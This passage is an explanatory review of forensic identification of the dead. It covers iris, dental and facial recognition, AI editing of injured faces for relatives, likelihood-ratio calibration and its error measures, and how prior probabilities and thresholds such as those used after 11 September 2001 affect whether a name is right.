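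Results varied in older studies reviewed in the same paper. In one, with 17 bodies, the best program had an equal error rate of 13% over the first 60 hours, and correct matches were rare by 17 days. In another, with 43 bodies, 19% to 30% of true matches were missed, depending on time since death, but there were no false matches. Temperature matters a great deal. Irises on bodies left outdoors became useless within a few days, but in a cold winter human examiners could still compare them after as long as 34 days.

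Almost all of these comparisons were between two images taken after death, so the main results show how well an iris stays recognisable from one mortuary session to the next. An investigator would need to match a dead person's eye to a record made in life, and only one person in the new dataset had images from both before and after death. The best program had an equal error rate of 1% on that person's eyes, which shows that a match is possible, but one person is too few to estimate a general error rate. Like those of the frontal sinus study, the results come from comparing pairs, so they do not include an FPIR for a search of a large gallery.

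### Teeth and the headline accuracy of AI

Bugelli, Calabrò and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 studies of AI in forensic identification and found a median accuracy of 91.4%. This figure is easy to misread because 56 of the studies estimated a person's sex and only 14 tried to identify an individual. Random guessing is right about half the time for sex, but only about once in 738 tries when picking a name from 738 people.

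According to the review, systems that identify individuals from dental X-rays or biometric features often reach rank-based success rates above 90%, but few AI systems had been tested on data from outside the place where they were developed. A high dental success rate from one hospital may not hold for another population or for X-rays of poorer quality. A rank-based rate also doesn't measure how a system performs when the missing person's X-rays are not in the gallery.

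### People comparing faces by hand

Human performance gives these figures some context. Wilkinson and colleagues tested a written protocol for comparing photographs of dead migrants and other forensic cases with pictures taken in life. The photographs showed 29 people, giving 841 possible pairs (29 × 29). A researcher with no previous experience of facial comparison first ruled out pairs that differed in sex, age, skin tone or visible marks, then compared the remaining faces feature by feature and rated the support for each match.

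The researcher accepted 27 of the 29 correct pairs and 9 of the 43 wrong pairs that reached the detailed comparison, a false positive rate of 21%. Those 43 were the difficult cases left after the first sorting. Measured against all 812 wrong pairs, the rate is about 1%. Both percentages are correct, but a person and a machine can be meaningfully compared only if their rates use the same denominator. All nine false positives had only limited or moderate support, while most of the correct matches had stronger support.

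An investigator who took the best-supported candidate for each body would have given three of the 29 the wrong name. Wilkinson and colleagues' correction (2024) gives the rates for this approach as 89.7% true positives, 6.9% false positives and 10.3% false negatives.

In one of the two missed matches, the researcher excluded the right person at the first stage because the body had a tattoo and a mole that were not visible in the photographs taken before death. Wilkinson and colleagues now recommend using only general characteristics, such as age and sex, at that stage.

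Three other people then examined 15 of the pairs. All three accepted every correct pair, but they differed on the eight wrong ones. The examiner with 30 years of practice accepted one. A colleague with two years' experience accepted five, mostly with limited support, and a newly trained examiner accepted two.

These results can't show whether people are better than software, because the researcher had 29 candidates, whereas Cognitec's algorithm searched several million portraits. Three-quarters of the bodies were fresh, and none had reached advanced decomposition. As in the Jena study, the right person was always among the candidates, so the test did not measure how often someone would choose a name for a body that had no match.

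### Editing a damaged face so that relatives can recognise it

Some software edits the photograph and leaves the recognition to people. *FlowID* (Ripoll, Bertoin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that removes wounds and blood from pictures of the dead, so that officials can show them to relatives or publish them. One of its developers works for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The aim is partly to spare families from having to look at a badly injured face that may turn out to be a stranger's.

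FlowID briefly trains Stable Diffusion 3, a model that generates images from text, on a single photograph of the injured face so that the model can reproduce that face. It then turns the picture most of the way into random noise, guided by a description of the injured face, and generates it again from a description that leaves out the injury. To limit the changes, FlowID uses the model's internal signals to locate the injury and copies everything outside that area from the original. In one example, this preserved a tattoo that the model would otherwise have altered.

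FlowID's developers could not share real mortuary photographs, so they built a test set from 755 pictures of 449 injured professional athletes. After each method edited out the injuries, they used a face recognition network to score how similar the result was to uninjured photographs of the same athlete, with 1 as the maximum. FlowID averaged 0.50 and its two closest competitors 0.48, but FlowID successfully removed the injuries in 95% of the pictures, compared with 52% and 67% for those two competitors.

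A living athlete with a cut forehead is a much easier subject than a body that has spent a week in the sea. The evaluation also used only automated measures, and a similarity of 0.50 does not mean a 50% chance of recognition. It did not test whether relatives recognised the right person or rejected the wrong one.

The main danger is that the edited picture looks like an ordinary photograph, so relatives can't tell which parts are real. Where a wound has destroyed part of the nose or jaw, the model generates a normal-looking replacement that may not resemble the original. The right family may pass over the picture because the nose is wrong, and another family may mistake it for a picture of their relative. After the Bali bombing, eight of the sixteen families who recognised a relative were wrong, even though they had looked at real faces. A bloody or distorted photograph at least gives people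 a reason to be careful. Running the edited picture through face recognition would make the problem worse, because the score would partly depend on features the model had generated.

Ripoll and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may mislead families. They want the responsible authorities to process the images on their own computers, share them only through official channels and label them clearly as renderings. Forensic professionals would still have to verify every recognition.

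### What is in use

The medical examiner's office in Dutchess County has used an iris comparison tool called PMExpert since May 2021. It produces a list of candidates, rates image quality and highlights the parts of the iris each match is based on. Bhuyian and colleagues report that staff found it easy to learn and that scans before and after autopsy gave comparable results. They do not report how many people it has helped to identify or how often its first candidate was wrong.

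FlowID is in use at several sites in Mexico and Colombia. Ripoll and colleagues report that it has contributed to identifying "several persons", including migrants recovered from the Mediterranean, but they give no count. To judge the system, readers would also need to know how many pictures officials had shown and how many recognitions later proved false. The need is large, since Mexico alone has more than 72,000 unidentified bodies.

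The ICRC's online gallery Trace the Face is mainly for finding living people. Its published figures show that it had reconnected 309 families from 7,677 photographs, or about one family for every 25 photographs. The rate is low, but publishing it gives families a realistic idea of what to expect.

Other reports describe what face recognition is intended to do. Biometric Update's *Face Forensics adapts biometric software for disaster victim identification* covers a product that its maker designed to match damaged faces and faces with closed eyes, at the request of an international agency trying to identify migrants. After the 2026 floods in Nepal, NowtrKit and FaceTagr offered to search for missing people by face, but the offer doesn't show that they found anyone. Police in Punjab did use face recognition on two dead men in September 2026, and one of the two names was wrong.

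## Turning a similarity score into a likelihood ratio

The scores on a candidate list rank the names but don't show how strong the evidence for each one is. To measure that strength, a laboratory runs the same software on many pairs of images whose identities it already knows, and uses the results to convert scores into likelihood ratios (LRs). *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) describes a shift towards LRs in facial comparison. But the recent studies of faces have used living or computer-generated people, so applying their results to the dead takes some care.

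### Why 0.93 is not 93%

Many face recognition programs compare two templates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical. It does not measure how often templates from two different people reach the same score. If a vendor squared all the scores, 0.93 would become 0.86, but the order of the candidate list and the chance that the top name is right would stay the same.

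In the sinus scans from Jena, the right person often ranked first with a score of only a few per cent. A score's value as evidence depends partly on how often comparisons between different people reach it, so a low score can be good evidence and a high score can be poor evidence.

### The two curves

For a score *s*, the LR is

LR(*s*) = *f*(*s* | same person) / *f*(*s* | different people)

where *f* is the probability density, or how thickly the scores of such pairs cluster around *s*. Imagine two curves drawn over the same scale. The LR is the height of the same-person curve at *s* divided by the height of the different-person curve.

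Suppose a laboratory tests a face program on living people. Scores for same-person pairs peak near 0.90, and scores for different-person pairs peak near 0.70. About 80 is the likelihood ratio for a score of 0.93, because 12% of same-person pairs and 0.15% of different-person pairs score between 0.92 and 0.94 (0.12 / 0.0015). Between 0.79 and 0.81, the shares are 2% of same-person pairs and 4% of different-person pairs. A score of 0.80 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which is weak evidence against the proposed name, even though 0.80 looks high.

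The probability that the name is right depends on how many people the body could be, as well as on the LR. In a gallery of a million strangers, about 1,500 would also score between 0.92 and 0.94, so an LR of 80 does not mean that the name is 80 times more likely to be right than wrong.

### Fitting and testing the conversion

Calibration starts with collecting pairs that resemble the case. For an unidentified body, these are mortuary photographs of people whose identity is certain, paired with the kinds of pictures that families and passport agencies supply. In *From data to a validated score-based LR system*, Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues (2024) consider an automated system feasible where a laboratory receives a steady flow of cases with the same question and method of analysis. Hundreds of bodies photographed in one mortuary after a disaster come closer to meeting this condition than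 a single body found in a river.

The laboratory then fits a rule that turns scores into LRs. Logistic regression, the most common choice for faces, assumes that the logarithm of the LR rises in a straight line with the score. For the invented program above, the line would be roughly

log<sub>10</sub> LR = 17 × (*s* − 0.82)

This gives an LR of 74 at 0.93, 1 at 0.82 and 0.46 at 0.80, close to the values from counting pairs. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) explains that the method turns each score into a probability and then into odds. Those odds reflect the mix of pairs in the training data. If the laboratory trained on ten times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs, it has to multiply the odds by ten to get the LR.

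Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators (PAV), sorts the pairs by score. Wherever the share of same-person pairs falls as the score rises, it merges neighbouring groups until the share no longer falls. The resulting staircase can follow the data more closely than logistic regression's line, but if the highest-scoring pairs are all same-person pairs, the top step has an infinite LR. Logistic regression avoids this by extending its line past the last data point, although the line is only a guess there.

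The laboratory then tests the rule on new pairs. Neither the images nor the people in them must have appeared in the data used for fitting. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, divided the test material into five parts so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data.

Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, cite a general property of correct LRs that provides a simple check. When two records come from different people, the probability of an LR of *t* or more is at most 1/*t*, so no more than 1% of different-person pairs should reach an LR of 100. If 3% do so in a large test, the system overstates the strength of its evidence.

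### Measuring the error

The usual summary of such a test is the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr):

Cllr = ½ × [ mean of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + mean of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + LR) over different-person pairs ]

Each pair adds a penalty, which is small when the LR points strongly in the right direction and grows as it points more strongly in the wrong one. A different-person pair with an LR of 1/100 adds a penalty of 0.01, one with an LR of 2 adds 1.6, and one with an LR of 100 adds 6.7. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that gives every pair an LR of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. A Cllr above 1 means that using the LRs as reported is worse by this measure than ignoring them.

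There is no agreed pass mark for Cllr values between 0 and 1. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems and found values for face comparison from 0.12 to 1.662. Much of that range probably reflects how difficult the test images were, so a Cllr means little without a description of those images.

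Cllr combines ranking errors and calibration errors. A system ranks well if same-person pairs get higher LRs than different-person pairs, and it is well calibrated if the LRs are the right size. A system that gives every same-person pair an LR of 80 and every different-person pair an LR of 1/80 has a Cllr of 0.02. If a programming error then multiplies every LR by 1,000, the ranking and the candidate lists stay the same, but different-person pairs now get an LR of 12.5 and the Cllr rises to 1.9. Conversely, a system that always returns an LR of 1 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

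To separate ranking error from calibration error, analysts apply PAV to the test results themselves, which gives the best calibration possible for that ranking, and then recalculate Cllr. The new value, Cllr-min, measures the ranking error, and the difference between Cllr and Cllr-min measures the calibration error. The rank-based success rates in the studies of faces, sinuses and teeth don't measure calibration, so a system that puts the right person first in 90% of searches may still produce badly wrong LRs.

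Cllr gives equal weight to misleading evidence in both directions, although false matches and missed matches cause different harms. It is also an average, so a good Cllr can hide serious errors for one group of people or one kind of image.

### When the test pairs do not resemble the body

The most obvious mismatch occurs when a system calibrated on living faces is used on dead ones. In both the Australian mortuary study and the Jena sinus study, scores for the same person fell but scores for different people hardly changed. The table applies that pattern to the invented face program, with made-up percentages for the dead.

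| Score | Different people | Same person, living | LR from living faces | Same person, dead | Correct LR for the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92–0.94 | 0.15% | 12% | 80 | 2% | 13 |
| 0.79–0.81 | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | 10% | 2.5 |

At a score of 0.93, the calibration based on living people overstates the evidence for a match sixfold, because few dead people score that high against their own photographs. At 0.80, the score slightly supports the proposed identity, but the same calibration counts it as evidence against. Using this calibration for the dead can therefore contribute to both false matches and missed matches, and a single correction factor would not fix both errors.

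Image quality has a similar effect in comparisons of living people. Geradts, a face comparison specialist at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 artificial people and rendered them as passport photographs, everyday scenes, security camera stills and video. A commercial system that forensic laboratories use had a Cllr of 0.127 on the stills and 0.347 on video. For one open-source program, adding image quality to the calibration cut the Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26. The earlier study *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* also found that calibrations using image quality or facial features did better than one using the score alone.

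A laboratory that leaves failed images out of its validation can make its results look better without meaning to, because it tests only the easy images. In Geradts's test, the commercial system's default setting for the smallest usable face caused it to find no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces from security cameras. Changing the setting reduced the failures to 3.3%. Leaving out failures matters in mortuary work, where many face photographs produce no template.

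Cleaning up the image may not help. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* tested CodeFormer, a program that sharpens faces by generating detail, and found that it raised the Cllr. This result supports the earlier concern about running a reconstructed face through face recognition.

The different-person pairs also have to come from the right population. Geradts calibrated each system once on a mixture of 18 ancestry groups and then compared the LRs with those from a separate calibration for each group. On security camera images and video, the shared calibration gave LRs that were too high for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European faces. The gap between the most affected groups was about fivefold. This happened because the different-person curve varies by group. The software gave strangers in the groups with inflated LRs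 higher similarity scores, and it falsely matched them at two to three times the average rate.

Part of this gap came from the image generator, which made people in some groups look too alike. A second generator halved the gap. Tests on real photographs found a gap in the same direction between Indian and white faces, but its size varied from about twofold on one collection of good-quality images to more than tenfold with some programs on another collection. The groups hardly differed on the artificial passport photographs. Geradts argues against calibrating separately for each group, partly because someone would have to establish which group a person belongs to. That may be impossible with a decomposed body. A mortuary handling drowned migrants from West Africa would still do better to test its software on West African faces than to rely on a validation that used mostly European faces.

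Relatives and lookalikes are harder still. A different-person curve normally comes from pairs of unrelated people, but a passenger list or a flooded village may include several siblings. In the same study, pairs chosen as lookalikes had an LR above 1 in 74% to 84% of comparisons and above 100 in 7% to 9%. Under the rule described earlier, at most 1% of ordinary different-person pairs should reach 100. Artificial "twins", made from the same written description, had an LR above 1 in 73% to 82% of comparisons, though the exact figures may not apply to real siblings. If a victim's brother is also missing, the laboratory needs to know how often pairs of brothers reach the observed score, which a test on unrelated people does not measure.

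### How large an LR the data can support

Suppose a laboratory sets a minimum score and tests it on 10,000 independent different-person pairs, and none of them passes. Dividing by an observed false match rate of zero would give an infinite LR, but the true rate need not be zero. If it is *p*, the probability of seeing no false match in 10,000 pairs is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the false match rate is about 3 in 10,000. If 90% of same-person pairs pass, the LR that the laboratory can support for a pass is

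0.90 / 0.0003 = 3,000

The denominator matters most. If the 90% pass rate came from only 20 same-person pairs, of which 18 passed, a cautious lower bound would be 72%, and the LR would fall to about 2,400. With the pass rate still at 90%, a single false match among the 10,000 different-person pairs would lower the LR more, to about 1,900. To support an LR of one million at that pass rate, the laboratory would need more than three million independent different-person pairs without a false match.

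Ten thousand independent pairs, with no person in common, require 20,000 people. A laboratory can make just over 10,000 pairs from 142 people by comparing everyone with everyone else, but each person then appears in 141 pairs, and one unusually ordinary face could cause many false matches. One of the real collections in Geradts's study produced 1.9 million different-person pairs from 800 people. Those people make only 400 pairs with nobody in common, which would support an LR of about 120 at the same pass rate. The full set contains more information than those 400 pairs, but much less than 1.9 million independent pairs would.

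The figure of 3,000 applies to the fact that the score passed the minimum, not to its exact value. A score far above the minimum may be stronger evidence, but without different-person pairs in that range the laboratory can't show how much stronger. The bound also accounts only for chance in the sampling. If the 10,000 pairs were living faces and the case concerns a dead one, the bound doesn't account for that difference.

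Forensic statisticians have several methods for keeping LRs within what the data can support. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* compares three that move LRs towards the neutral value of 1. The first uses Bayesian statistics with uninformative priors, so that a small sample produces cautious LRs. The second adds a penalty to logistic regression, which flattens the line. The third, empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB), sets limits from the test data. In the Netherlands Forensic Institute's open software module *lir.algorithms.bayeserror*, ELUB replaces any LR outside the limits with the nearest limit.

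These methods and the 10,000-pair calculation rest on the same concern but need not give the same number, because they make different allowances for errors the test did not happen to contain. Counting one imaginary false match in 10,000, for instance, would allow an LR of 9,000 instead of 3,000. In practice the limits can be lower than either. ELUB capped LRs at 1,000 in *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, which concerns telling real pictures from fakes. Guidance from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator also considers values above 1,000 unlikely when data are limited, according to Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*

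Aggadi and colleagues applied similar reasoning to human examiners. They fitted a statistical model to the spread of examiners' answers for each pair of faces in tests with known solutions, then calculated LRs from the model. In one test, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs on a seven-point scale, and the highest LR for any pair was about 27. The highest was about 50 in two European tests, and it reached 264 and 506 in other tests.

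A direct count from the first test gives nearly the same answer. Examiners chose the strongest statement in favour of a match in 158 of 684 judgments of same-person pairs (23%) and in 4 of 456 judgments of different-person pairs (0.9%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 26. A widely used European scale links comparable wording to likelihood ratios of at least 10,000.

The available tests provide no support for the numbers attached to examiners' strong statements. They don't prove that every such statement is exaggerated, because they deliberately included hard cases and eight different-person pairs were too few to demonstrate an LR in the thousands, however well the examiners did. Calibration is still needed when an examiner is asked to confirm a machine's candidate.

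### Do scores discard too much?

Some statisticians object to deriving LRs from similarity scores at all. A score measures how alike two records are but may ignore how typical they are. *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* argues that this makes scores based purely on similarity unsuitable.

In a hypothetical population, half the people have one of five common dental patterns, each shared by 10% of the population, and the other half have one of 5,000 rare patterns, each shared by 0.01%. A program reports only whether two patterns are identical. Two strangers have identical patterns about 5% of the time, so a match has a score-based LR of 20. An LR based on the pattern itself would be 10 for a common pattern and 10,000 for a rare one. The score-based LR is therefore too high by a factor of 2 for common patterns and too low by a factor of 500 for rare ones.

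Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, argue more broadly that many such methods test whether two records share some unknown source, when a court wants to know whether a trace came from one particular person. Using simulated measurements, they show that the two questions can produce different LRs for the same evidence, sometimes on opposite sides of 1. They also object that an LR can depend on which of two possible sources the analyst uses as the reference. They accept that scores may have some merit for making decisions, but not as LRs for updating a probability.

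Boonstra and colleagues reply that a score-based LR is correct but less informed. An LR of 20 is the correct value for someone who knows only that two dental patterns are identical. They prove that, if the probabilities are accurate, using more evidence never increases the expected loss of the best decision. On average, using the score is therefore at least as good as using nothing, and using the full records is at least as good as using the score. They answer the charge of incoherence by arguing that comparisons with two different references are different evidence, and that an analyst who uses both gets the same result in either order. They also criticise the simulations for fixing the source at chosen values, including one that would rarely occur.

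*From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) ranks the methods and reaches a similar conclusion. Systems that compare scores without reference to the particular person are the easiest to build and perform worst, but they are still better than having no likelihood ratio.

Both replies are mathematically sound, but they assume that the LRs are well calibrated, which is hard to establish for the faces of the dead. They also concern averages over many cases. In the dental example, 99.9% of coincidental matches between strangers involve a common pattern, for which the score-based LR is too high. The LR is therefore overstated mainly for the people most likely to be given the wrong name. The dispute is unresolved, and *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* maintains that methods that ignore typicality should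 not be used.

Using all the information is difficult even with simpler evidence. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, trained a model to calculate LRs directly from measurements of 18 elements in glass fragments. The model improved the Cllr by a factor of 4.5 over earlier models of its type, but an established system did better by a factor of 1.5. Face templates usually contain hundreds of numbers, and it is often unclear whether a neural network's score already reflects typicality.

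A practical compromise is to adjust the score for how ordinary the face is. In a method called T-norm, the software compares the unknown face with a fixed set of other people and measures how far the candidate's score exceeds theirs. A resemblance to the candidate then counts for less if the face also resembles many other people. Geradts tried this on real surveillance photographs of 130 people, using 600 artificial faces as the comparison set and a calibration trained only on artificial faces. The Cllr was 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 from a calibration trained on the real photographs, and far better than the 0.13 without T-norm. This suggests that a laboratory with few suitable photographs might be able to calibrate on artificial ones. However, Geradts chose the combination after trying several, and nobody has yet confirmed it on other collections. A variant that used only the 100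 most similar faces for each comparison narrowed the differences between ancestry groups, but on the surveillance photographs it gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1, compared with 0.5% for the simpler version.

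## From likelihood ratio to the probability that a name is right

An LR of 3,000, the figure from the earlier laboratory example, is close to proof when a light aircraft crashes with six people aboard. But if 5,000 people are missing, a name with that LR is more likely to be wrong than right. The prior probability, the chance that the name is right before anyone makes the comparison, is much lower in the second case.

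### Bayes' theorem in odds

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false, so that 75% becomes 3 to 1:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

Suppose that *v* people are missing, that the body is one of them, and that nothing yet favours any name. Each name then has a prior probability of 1/*v* and prior odds of 1/(*v* − 1). Converting the posterior odds back into a probability gives

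posterior probability = LR / (LR + *v* − 1)

With 5,000 people missing, an LR of 3,000 gives a probability of 3,000 / 7,999, or about 37.5%, that the name is right. Counting matches leads to the same answer. The right person's score had a 90% chance of passing the minimum, and a stranger's had a 0.03% chance. A search of all 5,000 names would therefore produce, on average, 0.9 correct matches and 1.5 false ones, so about 37.5% of the matches would be correct.

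A posterior of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1. Reaching it from prior odds of 1/4,999 requires an LR of 999 × 4,999, or about 5 million. To support that figure, a laboratory would need to test more than 16 million independent different-person pairs without a false match, far more than any face study described so far included.

| People missing | Posterior at an LR of 80 | Posterior at an LR of 3,000 | LR needed for 99.9% |
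|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 99.7% | 9,000 |
| 100 | 44.7% | 96.8% | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 75.0% | 1 million |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | 37.5% | 5 million |

### Choosing the prior

In *Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications*, the geneticist Bruce Budowle and three colleagues recommend starting from the total number of missing people and lowering it as investigators make identifications. They accept using other facts to narrow the list, but only when data support doing so. They also want the profession to agree on guidelines, because analysts could be tempted to shrink *v* to push a weak match over a threshold.

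Sex is usually the simplest fact to use. If 2,000 of the 5,000 missing people are women and the body is female, *v* falls to 2,000, and evidence with an LR of 3,000 gives a 60% probability that the name is right, instead of 37.5%.

Age is less straightforward. An anthropologist may estimate a skeleton's age at death as 50, plus or minus 10 years, and investigators may then keep only missing people between 40 and 60. But the 10 years are often only one standard deviation. In one set of reference data for men with a similar average age, the 95% range ran from 27 to 66. The shorter list may leave out the right person, and everyone still on it gets too high a prior. Budowle and colleagues consider such a range useful for deciding whom to check first, but not for ruling people out.

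Investigators also cannot multiply the frequencies of sex, age, height and ancestry as if they were independent. The paper compares this with *People v. Collins*, a 1968 robbery case in California. The prosecution had multiplied guessed frequencies for features such as a beard and a moustache, which often go together, and arrived at a probability of 1 in 12 million. The appeal court overturned the conviction.

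Where a body lies can change the prior more than anything else. Suppose 5,000 people are missing after a war, a grave holds 50 bodies, and a witness says that a certain man was buried there. The prior that a given body is his is 1/50 if the witness is right and 1/5,000 if investigators ignore the witness. A DNA result with an LR of 100,000 raises the first prior to a posterior of 99.95% and the second to 95.2%, so whether the identification meets a 99.9% threshold depends on how far investigators trust the witness. An official who gave the witness an even chance of being right would use a prior of 1/100 and only just reach 99.9%. Nobody has good data on how often such witnesses are right. Budowle and colleagues therefore suggest that scientists report the whole range and let the official who decides on identity judge the witness.

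All these calculations assume that the body belongs to somebody on the list. A study of a Slovenian grave dating from just after the Second World War used a prior of 1/89 because documents named 88 missing victims. Budowle and colleagues object that other people might also be buried there, which would make the prior too high. Even a passenger manifest can be wrong if someone travelled under a false name. If there is only a 50% chance that the right name is on a list of 5,000, each name's prior is 1/10,000, and an LR of 3,000 gives a 23% probability that the name is right.

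### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying the LR by the prior odds is valid only if the two use different information. The LR from a standard DNA comparison does not depend on where the body was found, so the location can go into the prior. A face score already partly reflects sex, age and ancestry, so a prior that also uses them would count some of the same information twice.

Suppose half of the 5,000 missing people are women, the body is female, and the software never matches a woman to a man. The laboratory measured its false match rate of 0.03% on a set of pairs in which half were a man and a woman and so could never match. Among pairs of women the rate is therefore 0.06%, and the LR for a match is 1,500. An analyst who cuts the list to the 2,500 women but keeps the LR of 3,000 counts the evidence from sex twice and gets a posterior of 55%. With the shorter list and the lower LR,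 the posterior is 37.5%, the same as with the full list and the LR of 3,000.

Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice when people are involved. If a family picks out a mortuary photograph and the software then compares it with a picture of their relative, both results depend on the same resemblance. An investigator who raises the prior because a name came first on the candidate list also counts the score twice. For this reason, Budowle and colleagues want analysts to set the prior before they see the DNA result, and the same rule makes sense for face comparisons.

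### Whether a prior can be objective

Biedermann, Taroni and Margot (2012), in *Reply to Budowle, Ge, Chakraborty and Gill-King*, reject the idea of computing priors objectively. They regard a probability as a person's degree of belief. On this view, giving every missing person the same prior is a choice that probability theory does not require. They fear that guidelines would turn a judgment into a fixed procedure, and they think legal decision makers are better placed than scientists to make that judgment.

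The prior 1/*v* is an assumption. After a landslide, for example, a body found in a house is more likely to be someone who lived there than someone from the next valley. But an operation with thousands of bodies also has to treat families alike. If each analyst chose their own prior, one family might receive a body while another body with equally strong DNA evidence stayed in storage. A written rule for the prior is still a judgment, but other people can check it and test how changing it affects the result.

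### The World Trade Center threshold

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a group of geneticists and statisticians called the Kinship and Data Analysis Panel (KADAP) advised New York's chief medical examiner on DNA identification. *Recommendations of the Kinship and Data Analysis Panel* records that in October 2001 KADAP accepted a posterior probability of 99.9% as sufficient for kinship matches, which compare remains with the DNA of relatives. The prior probability was 1/5,000, and the laboratory could raise it for particular cases, such as members of the emergency services. For direct matches with the missing person's own DNA, from a toothbrush for instance, the panel considered a likelihood ratio of 10 billion sufficient.

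Carmody, in *Statistical Threshold*, gives the laboratory's formula for the LR:

1 − (1 − 1/*L*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ *p*

Here *L* is the LR. In a direct match, 1/*L* is the chance that an unrelated person has the same DNA profile, so 1 − 1/*L* is the chance that the person does not. Raising this to the power *N* gives the chance that none of *N* unrelated people has it, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one coincidental match. *N* was 5,000, the estimated number of people reported missing, and *p*, the acceptable chance of error, was one in a million.

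Since 1/*L* is tiny, the left side is almost exactly *N*/*L*, so *L* has to be at least *N*/*p*, or 5 billion. Carmody gives 10 billion. The extra factor of two may be rounding, and it fits the panel's wish to be conservative.

With a prior of 1/5,000, an LR of 10 billion gives a posterior of about 99.99995%, much stricter than 99.9%. DNA-View's *"Closed" vs. "Open" Disaster*, an account by panel member Charles Brenner, explains why. The panel wanted a 99% chance of making no misidentifications, and for this purpose it assumed 10,000 victims. That allows an error rate of about one in a million for each name, which is Carmody's *p*.

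The kinship rule did not offer the same protection. *Kinship and Data Analysis Panel* (Budowle, 2021) lists an LR of 3 million next to the prior of 1/5,000, but together these give a probability of only 99.83% that the name is right. The same LR gives 99.9% if about 3,000 people are missing, which is close to the later count.

In September 2002, with 2,802 people on the list, the panel advised treating the disaster as closed and lowered the direct-match threshold to 4 billion. Where the sex of the remains was known, it recommended 2 billion for men and 200 million for women. If the required LR rose in proportion to the number of names, as the formula implies, the thresholds for men and women would add up to 4 billion, but they total 2.2 billion. Brenner disputes the panel's reasoning, arguing that the threshold could fall because fewer people were missing, whether or not the list was closed.

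The panel used a very different prior when relatives' DNA served only to confirm a match with a personal item. Investigators already had good reason to link the item to one missing person, so the prior was 50%, and an LR of about 1,000 was enough to reach a probability of 99.9%. The panel also said that an LR of 10 billion was not required. The chief medical examiner could accept a lower LR, depending on the other evidence.

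### Other numerical rules

The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) identifies victims of wars and disasters, starting with the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia. *A Comparison of the Statistical Significance in the Loci of the Promega* (Nacic, Omerovic and colleagues, 2004) reported that ICMP issued a DNA match report when the posterior reached 99.95%. Below that, staff looked for more relatives to test or examined more places in the DNA. At the time, 30,000 to 40,000 people were missing. If ICMP had used a prior of 1/30,000, a match would have needed an LR of about 60 million to reach the threshold.

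The 99.95% figure is more than twenty years old and may no longer be the rule. In ICMP's outline of the process, a legal authority evaluates all the available evidence after a DNA match and then confirms the identity. Similarly, in the 2004 account, a pathologist made the final decision after combining the DNA report with all the other evidence.

For laboratories in the United States, SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Missing Persons Casework* (2024) set neither a posterior threshold nor a standard prior. (SWGDAM is the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, which advises the FBI.) Laboratories report an LR and state the two hypotheses it compares, and a medical examiner or coroner makes the identification. In one of the guidelines' sample reports, an LR of 170,000 counts as "strong evidence" of identity. If 100 people are missing, that LR gives a posterior of 99.94%, but with 5,000 missing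 it gives 97%. The report's wording would be the same in both cases, so the medical examiner or coroner has to supply the prior.

The 99.9% rule is still in use. *Molecular Identification of the Italian Soldiers Found in the Second World War*, a recent study of a mass grave at Ossero, applied it with a prior based on 27 victims. An LR of about 26,000 is then enough, whereas with 5,000 missing people it would need to be about 200 times higher. Such a small list makes identification much easier, provided the grave contains only those 27 people.

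### One name and a whole operation

If the probability that an identification is correct is exactly 99.9%, the family faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving the wrong body. An operation that makes 5,000 identifications at that level should expect about five errors, and its chance of making none is below 1%. At 99.95%, it should expect 2.5 errors.

In practice, most posteriors will be well above the threshold. The expected number of errors is the sum of each name's chance of being wrong, so 4,000 names at 99.9999% and 1,000 at exactly 99.9% would produce about one error, almost certainly among the 1,000. An operation can keep a running total of these chances and see which cases add most to it. For a 99% chance of no error in 5,000 identifications, each name could have at most a two-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With equal priors, that requires an LR of about 2.5 billion.

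These totals count only errors caused by coincidental resemblance. If mortuary staff attach one label in a thousand to the wrong body, 5,000 identifications will contain about five errors however high the LRs are. The totals also assume that the LRs are well calibrated. If a system overstates its LRs sixfold, as in the earlier example of living and dead faces, a reported posterior of 99.9% should be about 99.4%, and 5,000 such identifications would include about 30 errors.

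### How searches multiply coincidences

The number of comparisons is the number of bodies times the number of missing people. If a mortuary compares 1,000 bodies with 5,000 names, it makes 5 million comparisons. If the false match rate is 0.03% and correct pairs pass 90% of the time, about 1,500 wrong pairs would pass, along with 900 correct ones.

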